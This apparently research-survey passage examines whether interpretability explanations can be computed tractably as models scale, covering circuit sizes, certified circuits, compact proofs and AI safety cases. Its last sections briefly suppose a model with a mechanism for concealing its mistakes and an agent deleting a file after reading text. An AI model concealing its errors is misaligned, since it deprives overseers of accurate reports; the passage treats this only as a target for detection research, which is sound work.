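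*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) limits how many positions some layers search, as well as how many they select. In the second half of the network, one layer scores the whole visible context, selects 512 entries for itself and builds a larger pool for later layers. In the paper's example, the pool holds 2,048 blocks of 8 positions, or 16,384 positions in total. Later layers either choose their own 512 from this pool or reuse an earlier choice, so the number of positions they score no longer grows with the context. The pool is still too large for an exact search, and a change anywhere in the context can affect which positions enter it.

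*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* also tests a method in which the model declares a set of context positions. In V4-Flash, the declared set determines how many positions the indexer scans and how much of the compressed context the other 20 layers read. If a model declared three documents out of 20, the declaration would resemble an explanation in large pieces, and the architecture would enforce part of it. But the model's stored entries for those documents may already contain information from earlier ones, and the undeclared documents may have influenced the declaration. One run with all the undeclared documents deleted from the prompt would show whether the answer stays the same without them. Establishing that the three documents are a sufficient reason would require testing every way of deleting the other 17, which takes 131,072 runs.

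## Which parameters stay small when models grow?

A small parameter helps with the next generation of models only if it grows much more slowly than the models do. Suppose a model's size n rises tenfold while the parameter k stays the same. A method that takes 2ᵏ · n steps will take ten times as long, but one that takes n⁵ steps will take 100,000 times as long.

The parameter k can grow slowly with n. If a method takes 2ᵏ · n steps, each extra unit of k doubles the number of steps, so raising k by about 3.3 multiplies it by ten. If k rises by that much each time n grows tenfold, k grows with the logarithm of n and the number of steps grows like n², which is still polynomial. The table shows how the number of steps changes when n rises tenfold and k starts at 20.

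| How k grows | New k | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20 | 10 times |
| With the logarithm of n | about 23 | 100 times |
| With the square root of n | 63 | about 9 × 10¹³ times |
| In proportion to n | 200 | about 1.5 × 10⁵⁵ times |

Some methods allow even less growth. For example, the exact search for smallest sufficient reasons in binarized networks is feasible at a width of three but infeasible at four, so a parameter that grows at all with model size can't keep such a method tractable.

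### Numbers that developers keep small to save money

A model is cheaper to run when it uses only some of its parameters for each token, so developers have a reason to limit active parameters whether or not they care about explanations. The table compares successive models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The figures for the older models come from the developers' technical reports on DeepSeek's V2 and V3 and Moonshot's K2.

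| | DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 236 billion | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active per token | 21 billion | 37 billion | 49 billion | 32 billion | 104 billion |
| Share active | 8.9% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Routed experts used | 6 of 160 | 8 of 256 | 6 of 384 | 8 of 384 | 16 of 896 |
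| Layers | 60 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 93 |
| Width | 5,120 | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Weight precision | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit (routed experts) | 8-bit | 4-bit |

As DeepSeek's models grew almost sevenfold, their number of active parameters more than doubled, even though the share of parameters that were active fell by almost two thirds. The computation needed for an exact search depends on the number, so the falling share is less encouraging than it looks. The number of experts used per layer barely changed, which makes it the best candidate here for a parameter that stays small.

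Moonshot instead doubled the experts used per layer between K2 and K3, which squares the number of subsets to test in one layer. K3 also has more layers, so a token passes through up to about 1,500 routed experts, compared with about 480 in K2, and the number of sets of three experts rises about thirtyfold. Evidently, a developer that wants to save money will still use more experts when it expects the benefits to justify the expense.

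Developers will probably continue to have reason to use only a small share of a model's feed-forward weights for each token. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites earlier work in which the efficiency advantage of mixtures of experts over dense models kept widening with scale. That supports the view that a token needs only a small fraction of those weights, but the number used per token can still grow as models get much larger.

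In attention, also, some numbers are capped while others grow. DeepSeek fixes the number of entries that its sparse attention layers select for each token, so that number stayed small while the maximum context grew from 128,000 tokens in V3 to a million. But some V4-Flash layers read the whole context in compressed form, and the number of entries they read grows in proportion to the context, from about 1,000 for 128,000 tokens to 7,800 for a million.

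Precision is the most likely of these parameters to stay small, because it has fallen in each generation and larger models don't require it to rise again. But it is the least useful on its own, because the methods that benefit from low precision also need narrow layers.

### Numbers that researchers choose

Researchers can keep the number of input pieces or active features constant however large models become, but they have to give up something else. If they always divide a full context into 20 pieces, each piece grows from 6,400 tokens in a 128,000-token context to 50,000 in today's million-token context. The exact search still takes a million runs, but its answer is much less specific.

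Keeping the number of active features small makes the description of the model less accurate. No published series of dictionaries shows how many active features it takes to describe successive frontier models equally well. Anthropic's two cross-layer transcoders suggest, if anything, that larger models would need more active features to keep the error constant.

The number of non-zero weights is harder to keep small, because ordinary training doesn't push weights to exactly zero and forcing it to do so makes a model far more expensive. Frontier developers don't train their models this way, so there is no trend across them.

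### Do circuits grow with the model?

We have to measure a circuit's size because developers don't choose it. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* for Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four simple tasks, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". The nodes were attention heads and whole feed-forward networks, and a circuit had to reach at least 80% of the full model's performance.

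Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the average number of nodes, depending on the task. These correlations don't measure how fast circuits grow. They could be the same whether a circuit gained one node or doubled in size each time the model doubled. On the task they studied most closely, Tigges and colleagues found that models of different sizes used broadly the same algorithm, so the extra nodes don't necessarily mean a more complicated method.

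*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that can be used to estimate the growth. The models' task was to copy a token from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The search removed a connection if doing so changed the output by less than a threshold. The last column is the share of connections kept multiplied by the number in the whole model.

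| Model | Connections in the model | Threshold | Share kept | Connections in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 30.9% | about 410 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 12.3% | about 1,400 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 4.4% | about 3,500 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9.1% | about 900 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2.8% | about 2,300 |

The circuit's share of the model's connections falls mostly because larger models have more connections, not because their circuits are smaller. Circuit size varies more with the number of layers and heads than with the number of parameters. The 1B model has fewer layers and heads than the 410M model, and its circuit is about a quarter of the size.

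Some of these comparisons are unfair because they use different thresholds, and moving to a neighbouring threshold can change a circuit's size by a factor of two or three. Two pairs of models share a threshold. From 70M to 1B, parameters increase 14-fold and the circuit roughly doubles, though the 70M model was poor at the task. From 160M to 1.4B, parameters increase ninefold and the circuit grows by about 60%. The circuits grow much more slowly than the parameter counts, but these figures probably understate the true rate, because in both pairs the larger model's circuit reproduced that model's output less accurately than the smaller model's circuit did.

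Some of the connections may not be needed. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search with common and rare words and found that, in every model above 70M, the connections shared by most of the resulting circuits gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The overlap between two circuits from separate searches on the same kind of input, as a share of all the connections in either, fell from about 80% in the 70M model to 39% in the 1.4B model. Larger models seem to have more interchangeable routes to the same answer, so a search can return more different circuits, and any one of them identifies the mechanism less precisely.

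The number of attention heads that matter for copying may hardly grow with model size. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports circuits of 3 to 11 heads in models ranging from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to OLMoE, with 7 billion. Pythia-410M had the largest circuit, with 11 of its 384 heads, and OLMoE used 4 of its 256. Eleven heads have only 2,048 subsets, so one can test them all. But copying is a simple skill that small models already have, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that only large models can do.

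Architecture can affect circuit size more than model size does. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six models. Circuits were concentrated in one or two heads in the models that used grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, and were more diffuse in models of similar size with separate keys and values. Developers adopted grouped-query attention to make models cheaper to run, and the smaller circuits are a side effect.

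All these counts depend on what we count as a part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies five models that have 234 to 1,188 attention heads and feed-forward networks together, but 229,376 to 350,208 feed-forward neurons. A circuit with 10% of the units therefore has about 23 to 119 heads and feed-forward networks, or about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons.

The large parts were not very informative. With one of the two search methods, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Neurons were much more specific to a task, but typically only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit recurred in the circuits for at least half of the examples. So we may learn little about a task from a small circuit of large parts. Large parts also get larger as models grow. In Kimi K3, such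 a count could treat all the routed experts in one layer as a single part.

### Methods that don't need a small parameter

If no parameter stays small enough, one can settle for a method whose running time is polynomial in every parameter but which may not find the smallest circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called CircuitLasso. It records a model's activations on many inputs and predicts each unit's activation as a weighted sum of earlier units' activations. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero, and the remaining ones form the circuit.

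Suppose the method examines L places in the model with d units each, on M inputs. There are L(L − 1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later place, and each pair has d² possible connections. Fitting the weights to within ε of the best possible score takes on the order of 1/√ε rounds, so the total cost is on the order of

M · L(L − 1) · d² / (2√ε).

With 60 places, 7,168 units in each, 10,000 inputs and ε = 0.01, this takes about 9 × 10¹⁵ steps, ignoring constant factors. A supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about a hundredth of a second. Making the layers ten times as wide multiplies the number of steps by 100, and making them ten times as wide with ten times as many places multiplies it by about 10,000. This growth is steep but predictable, with no exponential term.

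Learned features take more computation because d becomes the size of the dictionary. With a million features at each place, the same calculation takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ steps, or three minutes on the same machine, and each pair of places has a trillion possible connections to store. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) describes a method that links features in neighbouring layers, and reports that the computation it needs is proportional to the product of the number of layers, the size of the dictionary and the length of the text. If all three rise tenfold, the computation rises a thousandfold.

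CircuitLasso is fast, but it gives a weaker kind of explanation. Because it never intervenes on the model, it can connect two units merely because both depend on a third that it didn't record. Yin and colleagues describe the result as a skeleton of dependencies rather than a measurement of causal effects. On a benchmark of models with known circuits, it was about as accurate as methods that estimate the effects of interventions, which is a good reason to use it for generating hypotheses. However, CircuitLasso doesn't show that the circuit it finds is sufficient, or that no smaller one exists.

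### Why one number rises when another falls

A model that can do more has to store more information, and keeping one of its dimensions small can shift that information into another. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a version of this for networks that compute many learned features at once.

The main example is a network that combines pairs of features. It might compute "the text is about law and in French" from "the text is in French" and "the text is about law". Four input features form six pairs. Suppose the same architecture must be trainable to output the six results in any order. There are 720 orders, and each needs a different setting of the weights. Nine bits have only 512 settings, so the weights must contain at least ten bits.

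A million pairs require about 18.5 million bits by the same count. If each weight has 4 bits, the network needs at least 4.6 million weights, and if they form a single square matrix, the layer must be at least 2,150 units wide. In general, computing m features takes on the order of m · log m bits, so with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, the width must grow at least as fast as √(m · log m). Adler and Shavit show that this remains true if the network may make some mistakes, and construct a network that comes close to the limit.

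Representing features takes much less width than computing them. If only a few are active at a time, a layer can represent m features with a width on the order of log m, as long as it doesn't have to compute anything new from them. So the number of directions that fit into a layer is a poor guide to how many features it can compute.

Gao and colleagues note that specifying which L0 of a weight-sparse model's N weights are non-zero takes roughly L0 · log N bits. The positions of the zeros therefore store information too, and a wider layer offers more positions. The table combines this with the bound above to give the fewest non-zero 4-bit weights that can hold 18.5 million bits in one square matrix.

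| Width | Non-zero weights | Average per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,150 | 4.6 million | 2,150 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 million | 160 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7 million | less than 1 |

These are minimums from counting, and a working network may need more. A simple network with a separate hidden unit for each pair comes close to the minimum, with a million units and two incoming weights per unit. The table shows why a layer can't be narrow and also have few connections per unit. This affects the search described in the section on circuits, because the number of candidate circuits depends on the number of connections per unit. For circuits of five units, the bound is about 4,700 candidates with two connections per unit and about 7 × 10¹⁸ with 2,150.

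*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes limits of the proof. The proof concerns an architecture that must be able to learn any task in a large family, whereas a particular trained model performs only one. For example, if the task is always to compute every pair of d features, a network can do it with a width of roughly √d. This is well below what the bound requires for the same number of outputs when the choice and order of the pairs can vary. Language models have to learn from whatever data they receive, so a requirement of this kind is plausible for them, but nobody has proved it.

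The bound also applies to the total number of bits, and a model can gain bits without getting wider. Kimi K2 and K3 have the same width, but K3 has more layers and more than twice as many experts. Adding experts has let developers multiply total parameters while keeping width and active parameters fairly small, but it doesn't reduce how much someone would have to explain to cover the whole model.

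The link between width and active features is less certain. Adler and Shavit's construction works when at most two features are active at once, and extending it to v active features multiplies the width it needs by a factor that grows like v · 2ᵛ. That expression equals 8 for two features, 10,240 for ten and about 10³² for a hundred. No one has proved that every design needs this factor. Real models seem to handle around a hundred or more active features, so they must use a more efficient method, perhaps one that tolerates errors.

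Only experiments support some of the other trade-offs. When Gao and colleagues made models of a given size sparser, circuits got smaller and predictions got worse. They found this using their own training method on Python code, and better training might reduce the harm to predictions. They also found that wider models did better with the same number of non-zero weights, which fits the counting argument, since a wider model has more ways to place those weights.

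Shi and colleagues describe another experiment, by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in which a network with 50 hidden units had to process 100 features. When trained on the usual squared error, the network handled 50 features and ignored the rest. When training penalised large errors more heavily, the network spread its errors over all 100. Each feature then used five to seven units, and each unit served ten to twelve features. The network's width was unchanged, but covering all the features made the circuit for each one larger.

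## Do worst-case results apply to trained networks?

The worst-case hardness results in the earlier sections rule out a fast method that works for every network, but few trained networks resemble the constructions in the proofs. Trained networks might still be easy to explain even if no structural parameter stays small enough.

SAT solvers are an encouraging precedent. SAT is NP-complete, yet solvers often settle formulas from practical problems quickly. They can also be applied to several of the questions about circuits on a single input.

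Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have structure, such as redundancy, that would let general-purpose heuristics work well. But they think the evidence so far is against this. Different heuristics often find different circuits for the same behaviour, and many of these circuits either fail to reproduce the behaviour faithfully or contain parts it doesn't need. The results also vary a lot between tasks and settings.

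This evidence isn't conclusive. A poor heuristic can fail on easy problems too, and a search for a small circuit fails if the network doesn't contain one. To show that trained networks are hard cases, researchers would have to compare heuristics with exact methods on the same networks, but exact methods run only on very small ones.

Adolfi and colleagues add that researchers need to characterise any benign structure before they can design algorithms around it with useful guarantees. This is clearly right for guarantees about running time. If a SAT solver finishes, its answer is right even if nobody knows why it was fast, but without knowing why, nobody can promise that it will finish on the next network. Heuristics always finish, but users can't tell when they have missed a smaller circuit.

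### Circuits with one known breaking point

Adolfi and colleagues also define a weaker target than a smallest circuit, called a quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the behaviour and has at least one known breaking point, which is a unit whose removal from the circuit changes the output. All the other units may be superfluous.

A binary search finds such a circuit quickly. We number the units from 1 to n and let Cⱼ be the circuit made of the first j units. Cₙ is the whole network, so it works, and we can assume that the empty circuit C₀ doesn't. We test the circuit halfway between them, then search the lower half if it works and the upper half if it fails. After about log₂ n tests, we reach a j for which Cⱼ works and Cⱼ₋₁ fails, so unit j is a breaking point. For a single input, each test is one run, so the search takes 20 runs for a million units. But the circuit it finds has j units, which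 could be as many as 900,000 or more.

Automated circuit discovery, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes through a network's components one at a time and removes those that make little difference to the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a method this fast is unlikely to find minimal circuits but well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network that shows what such a search can miss. The network has two binary inputs and six components, and it outputs 1 when an odd number of components equal 1. Component v₁ copies the second input, v₂ and v₃ copy the first, v₄ and v₅ equal 1 when the inputs differ, and v₆ is always 0. The pair v₂ and v₃ adds either 0 or 2 to the number of components that equal 1, as does the pair v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals the second input.

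A greedy search can remove v₆. After that, removing any single component gives a wrong output for some input, so the search stops with five components, whatever order it tries them in. But v₁ alone computes the same output. The table shows how much the notions of minimality differ in this network.

| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing one known component breaks it | all six components |
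| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁ to v₅ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂ and v₄ |
| Smallest | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

In general, one greedy pass doesn't guarantee even a locally minimal circuit, because a component that was essential when tested can become unnecessary after later removals. Repeating the pass until no component can be removed does guarantee one, but may take on the order of n² tests for n components. For 1,000 components, that is about a million tests, compared with 1,000 for a single pass and 10 for the binary search.

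### Explanations with exceptions

Another relaxation, the probabilistic sufficient reason, is a set of input features that, when fixed, preserves the output for at least a share γ of the ways to fill in the other features. For the bank's applicant with all three advantages, fixing "has a steady job" preserves the approval in three cases out of four, so it qualifies at γ = 0.75. At γ = 0.6 the empty set qualifies, because the bank approves five of the eight possible applicants.

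Allowing exceptions can make explanations shorter, but it also makes them harder to compute exactly. A single exception refutes a strict sufficient reason, whereas checking a probabilistic one requires counting the exceptions. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) cites proofs that computing such explanations is NP^PP-hard in general. This class combines searching with counting and contains Σ₂ᵖ, the class for finding smallest strict reasons.

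*Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* (Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider, 2026) nevertheless gives fixed-parameter tractable algorithms for three simple kinds of model. For decision sets and decision lists, the parameter is the number of rules, and for decision trees it is the number of leaves with the rarer output. The problem for trees is in XP when the parameter is explanation size. These results were already known for strict explanations, but the earlier techniques couldn't handle counting.

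In the bank example, the house rule covers four of the eight possible applicants, and the rule about the job and the guarantor covers two. One applicant satisfies both, so the bank approves 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. With s rules, this calculation has up to 2ˢ terms, however many features there are.

The algorithm also avoids trying every set of features by grouping those that play the same part in every rule, as the job and the guarantor do here. Each rule requires a given feature to be true, requires it to be false, or doesn't mention it, so there are at most 3ˢ groups. Features in the same group are interchangeable for the count, so the algorithm has to consider only a limited number of ways to choose from the groups. None of this covers neural networks, which don't come with a short list of rules.

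Exceptions also cause trouble for greedy search, because fixing an extra feature can make a probabilistic explanation worse. Take an applicant who has only a house. With no features fixed, the bank approves 62.5% of possible applicants, but fixing her lack of a job lowers this to 50%. An explanation may therefore look minimal when we remove features one at a time, even though removing several at once would leave a valid explanation.

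The worst case seems to be rare in practice, at least in decision trees. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) cites experiments in which 99.8% of the approximate explanations computed for trees were provably subset-minimal. This is good evidence that typical cases can be much easier than the worst case, although trees are among the simplest models. A subset-minimal explanation can also be much larger than the smallest one. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) write in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* that even for trees, any efficient method is unlikely to find small probabilistic reasons. They propose a looser definition under which there is an efficient method for linear models.

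### Certified circuits

Researchers have also tried to prove exact guarantees for particular trained networks, as Hadad and colleagues did for circuits in image classifiers. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network and feed both the same image. A verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every image in a small region around that image.

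They ran a greedy search with this test on four classifiers of the kind used in an annual competition for verifiers. The components were single neurons in the digit classifier. In the other three, they were convolutional filters, each of which detects one pattern across the whole image. For comparison, they ran the same search with sampled images in place of proofs. The table gives averages over 100 circuits per classifier. "Robust" is the share of circuits found by sampling that stay within the tolerance across the whole region. All the certified circuits stay within it.

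| Images | Components, sampling | Robust, sampling | Components, certified | Time, sampling | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 3 min |

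Finding certified circuits takes a great deal of time, but they have at most about three more components on average than circuits found by sampling. More than half of the sampled circuits fail somewhere in the region, although the images in it differ only slightly from the original.

A stricter definition of faithfulness also solves the problem with greedy search. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit's output to stay nearly right for a whole range of values of the removed components, instead of setting them to zero. Adding a component back then never makes the circuit unfaithful, just as fixing an extra input feature never spoils a sufficient reason, because the component takes a value that the requirement already covered.

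This argument requires the range to include mixtures in which different components take their values from different inputs, even if the network never produces such mixtures. One greedy pass then gives a subset-minimal circuit.

Hadad and colleagues also tested whether circuits were robust when only the values of the removed components changed. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting these values to zero or to their averages were robust, depending on the classifier and the method. Certified circuits of similar size took between 3 and 90 minutes to find.

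In some cases, researchers can prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. Under the stricter definition, every working circuit shares at least one component with every blocking set, a set of components whose removal makes any circuit fail. The smallest set that overlaps with every blocking set is a smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues listed only blocking sets of up to three components, which gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. In some runs, the greedy search returned a circuit whose size equaled this bound, so no smaller circuit exists. These networks are far smaller than language models, but showing that a greedy search does well on trained networks would require this kind of evidence.

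### Undecided units

Certification time depends heavily on how many units are undecided. Many networks use ReLU units, which compute max(0, z) for a weighted sum z. If z is positive for every input in the region, the unit outputs z, and if z is always negative, it outputs zero. In both cases the unit is linear over the region and easy to analyse. A unit is undecided if z may be positive for some inputs in the region and negative for others.

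With u undecided units, a verifier can check each of the 2ᵘ ways to make them active or inactive. The network is linear in each case, so linear programming finds its largest output in polynomial time. Verification is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in u, whatever the network's width and depth. Twenty undecided units give about a million cases and forty give about a trillion, although good verifiers can rule out many cases at once.

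Suppose the bank's three inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. The sum b + c − 1 then ranges from −1 to 1, so h₁ can be active or inactive. The same is true of h₃, which gives four cases. If each input can only vary between 0.9 and 1, all three hidden units are always active, so there is only one case.

A developer could try to keep u small by adding a training penalty for undecided units, those whose sum can take both signs within a chosen distance of the training examples. But a network with no undecided units in a region is linear there, so a strong penalty would limit what the network can compute.

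The number of undecided units, u, also depends on the region. A short sufficient reason leaves most features free, which makes the region larger and usually leaves more units undecided. So u is most likely to be small for guarantees about slight changes to an input. For transformers, a small u isn't enough, because attention isn't linear even when every ReLU unit is decided.

### When the smallest explanation is known

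The sorting algorithm in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* finds provably smallest explanations for models whose features don't interact. The table compares these explanations with subset-minimal ones from a greedy search that tries to remove the least sensitive features first. Two of the datasets concern credit decisions and the third breast cancer.

| Data | Features, smallest | Features, greedy | Seconds, smallest | Seconds, greedy |
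|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 16.3 | 36 | 637 |
| CREDIT | 3.76 | 3.82 | 133 | 408 |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 | 9.5 | 318 | 250 |

Because the size of the smallest explanation is known, greedy search on trained models can be compared with the true minimum, which is rarely possible. On CREDIT, its explanations were very close to the minimum size, but on Breast Cancer they were four times the minimum. The order of removal mattered a lot. When the search went through the CREDIT features in their listed order, its explanations averaged 12.4 features.

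Replacing the proofs with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per check reduced the time to 5 to 7 seconds on the two credit datasets. It also produced smaller explanations, but only 31% of those for CREDIT and 25% for FICO HELOC were sufficient. The others were too small because the samples missed an extreme value of some feature's network.

### Compact proofs

A proof about a model's average performance doesn't have to cover every part of the model exactly. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an understanding of how a model works to make such proofs shorter. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head, a width of 32 and no feed-forward part, for a total of about 8,300 weights. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

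The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the largest number is 50 and the others are all 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention. If the others are all 40 or less, the 50 gets nearly all the attention.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this knowledge and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it requires. These are three of the strategies.

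| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Treat copying and attention separately, and check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the simple form of the attention pattern | 2.1 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second and loses another 25 points.

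The second proof also scales better. There are 64ᵏ possible sequences of k numbers, so going from four numbers to ten multiplies the work of the brute-force proof by at least 69 billion. Because the second proof uses an understanding of the mechanism, its work grows only with k², or about sixfold for the same change.

The bounds get weaker because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small terms, each between −0.1 and 0.1. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 1 or less. A short proof that doesn't account for how they combine has to allow for a total of 10, which may be enough to change the answer. One of the shortest strategies used a crude bound on such terms, and its proved accuracy was about 0.0003%, compared with 1.6% from guessing.

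Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors and consider it a key challenge for the approach. It probably gets worse with depth, because each layer adds leftover terms that later layers can amplify. Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful explanations, which leave less out, tend to give tighter bounds.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to score explanations from any method. This approach turns an explanation E of a model with weights θ into a program V(θ, E) that computes a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. A good explanation gives a high bound with little computation. The paper lists work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as later uses of compact proofs.

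### Many circuits for one behaviour

A proof that a circuit is faithful doesn't show that it is the only faithful one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained networks small enough that every circuit could be listed. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly.

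Each circuit also had many possible interpretations. For example, a network can compute XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the other way round". Méloux and colleagues looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates consistent with their activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

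The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two to five units, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

It is unclear how far this carries over to large models trained on many tasks. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Each is a valid circuit for the whole network when combined with all the earlier layers. But those last layers had only three units each, so they left most of the network unexamined.

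Most of the circuits in these counts are not the smallest possible, because adding harmless units to a working circuit gives another working circuit. Choosing the smallest would eliminate many of them, but Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one should reject an explanation because it has one more unit than a completely different one. The bank's network has three smallest circuits for the applicant with all three advantages, because any one of its hidden units is enough. Circuits that share the minimum size may also describe different computations.

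This redundancy makes it easier to find some working circuit, which is the kind of benign structure Adolfi and colleagues had in mind. But it also makes any one circuit less informative, as with the larger Pythia models. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may serve equally well if the aim is only to predict or control the behaviour.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) considers explanations that consist of enough input features to recover a model's output on every allowed input. If all combinations of feature values are allowed, the smallest such explanation is unique and consists of exactly those features that can change the output on their own. If some combinations are missing, there may be several smallest explanations. For example, if people have a job exactly when they have a house, a rule that depends on the house could use the job instead.

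Simas tested this on a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to recover every prediction. Over all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations, the minimum was 15 blocks. For each of the four extra blocks, a pair of inputs shows why the tree needs it. For example, two inputs that differ only in the top-left block get different predictions.

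## What could a safety case claim on the basis of small parameters?

Simas's explanation of the digit classifier was complete for 510 test images but not for all possible inputs. Anyone who uses an explanation to argue that a system is safe has to say whether it is complete for a set of tested inputs or for every possible input. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Some claims therefore have to hold while training is still changing the model.

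*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy despite being able to cause harm, or that people should defer to credible AI advisers. Interpretability could contribute to any of the first three, depending on what researchers can establish about the model.

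### Four kinds of claim

Each claim in the table poses a different explanation problem, so a different parameter has to be small.

| Claim | Explanation problem | Small parameters that would help |
|---|---|---|
| This output arose for this reason | Find a sufficient reason, contrastive explanation or circuit for one input | Number of yes-or-no input pieces, or size of a set of units named in advance |
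| This mechanism exists | Find a circuit and test it on stated inputs | Circuit size together with connections per unit |
| No mechanism of this kind exists | Rule out every candidate circuit | Circuit size together with connections per unit, plus a reason to think that larger circuits don't matter |
| This behaviour holds on all inputs | Prove that no input produces a forbidden output | Number of yes-or-no inputs, number of undecided units, or width and threshold in a binarized network |

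The reason for a single output is the easiest to establish exactly. If an agent deletes a file after reading 20 paragraphs, investigators can run it on all of the roughly one million subsets of those paragraphs and find which paragraphs led to the deletion. This explains the deletion in terms of the text, not in terms of what happened inside the model.

Developers who claim that a mechanism exists should also state whether they mean that it is sufficient to produce the behaviour or that ablating it stops the behaviour, which Adolfi and colleagues treat as separate questions. If approval were a dangerous output in the bank's network, a developer who found the sufficient circuit h₂ and removed it could not claim to have stopped the behaviour, because h₁ and h₃ would remain. To support that claim, the developer would need an ablation test on the whole network.

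Claims about all inputs are the hardest to support. Kimi K3's full context allows about 10 to the power of 5.5 million different texts, so nobody can check them one by one. Researchers have used certified circuits and compact proofs to prove claims like this, but only for small regions around an image or for tiny transformers. Keeping the number of undecided units small is not enough to prove such a claim for a transformer.

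### When a search finds nothing

Suppose researchers suspect that a model has a mechanism for concealing its mistakes. If they find a candidate circuit, they can run it alone, remove it from the model and use it to predict new failures, as Gao and colleagues did with the bracket circuit. They can use any search method to find the candidate, even an unreliable one, because the tests on the stated inputs will expose a wrong answer.

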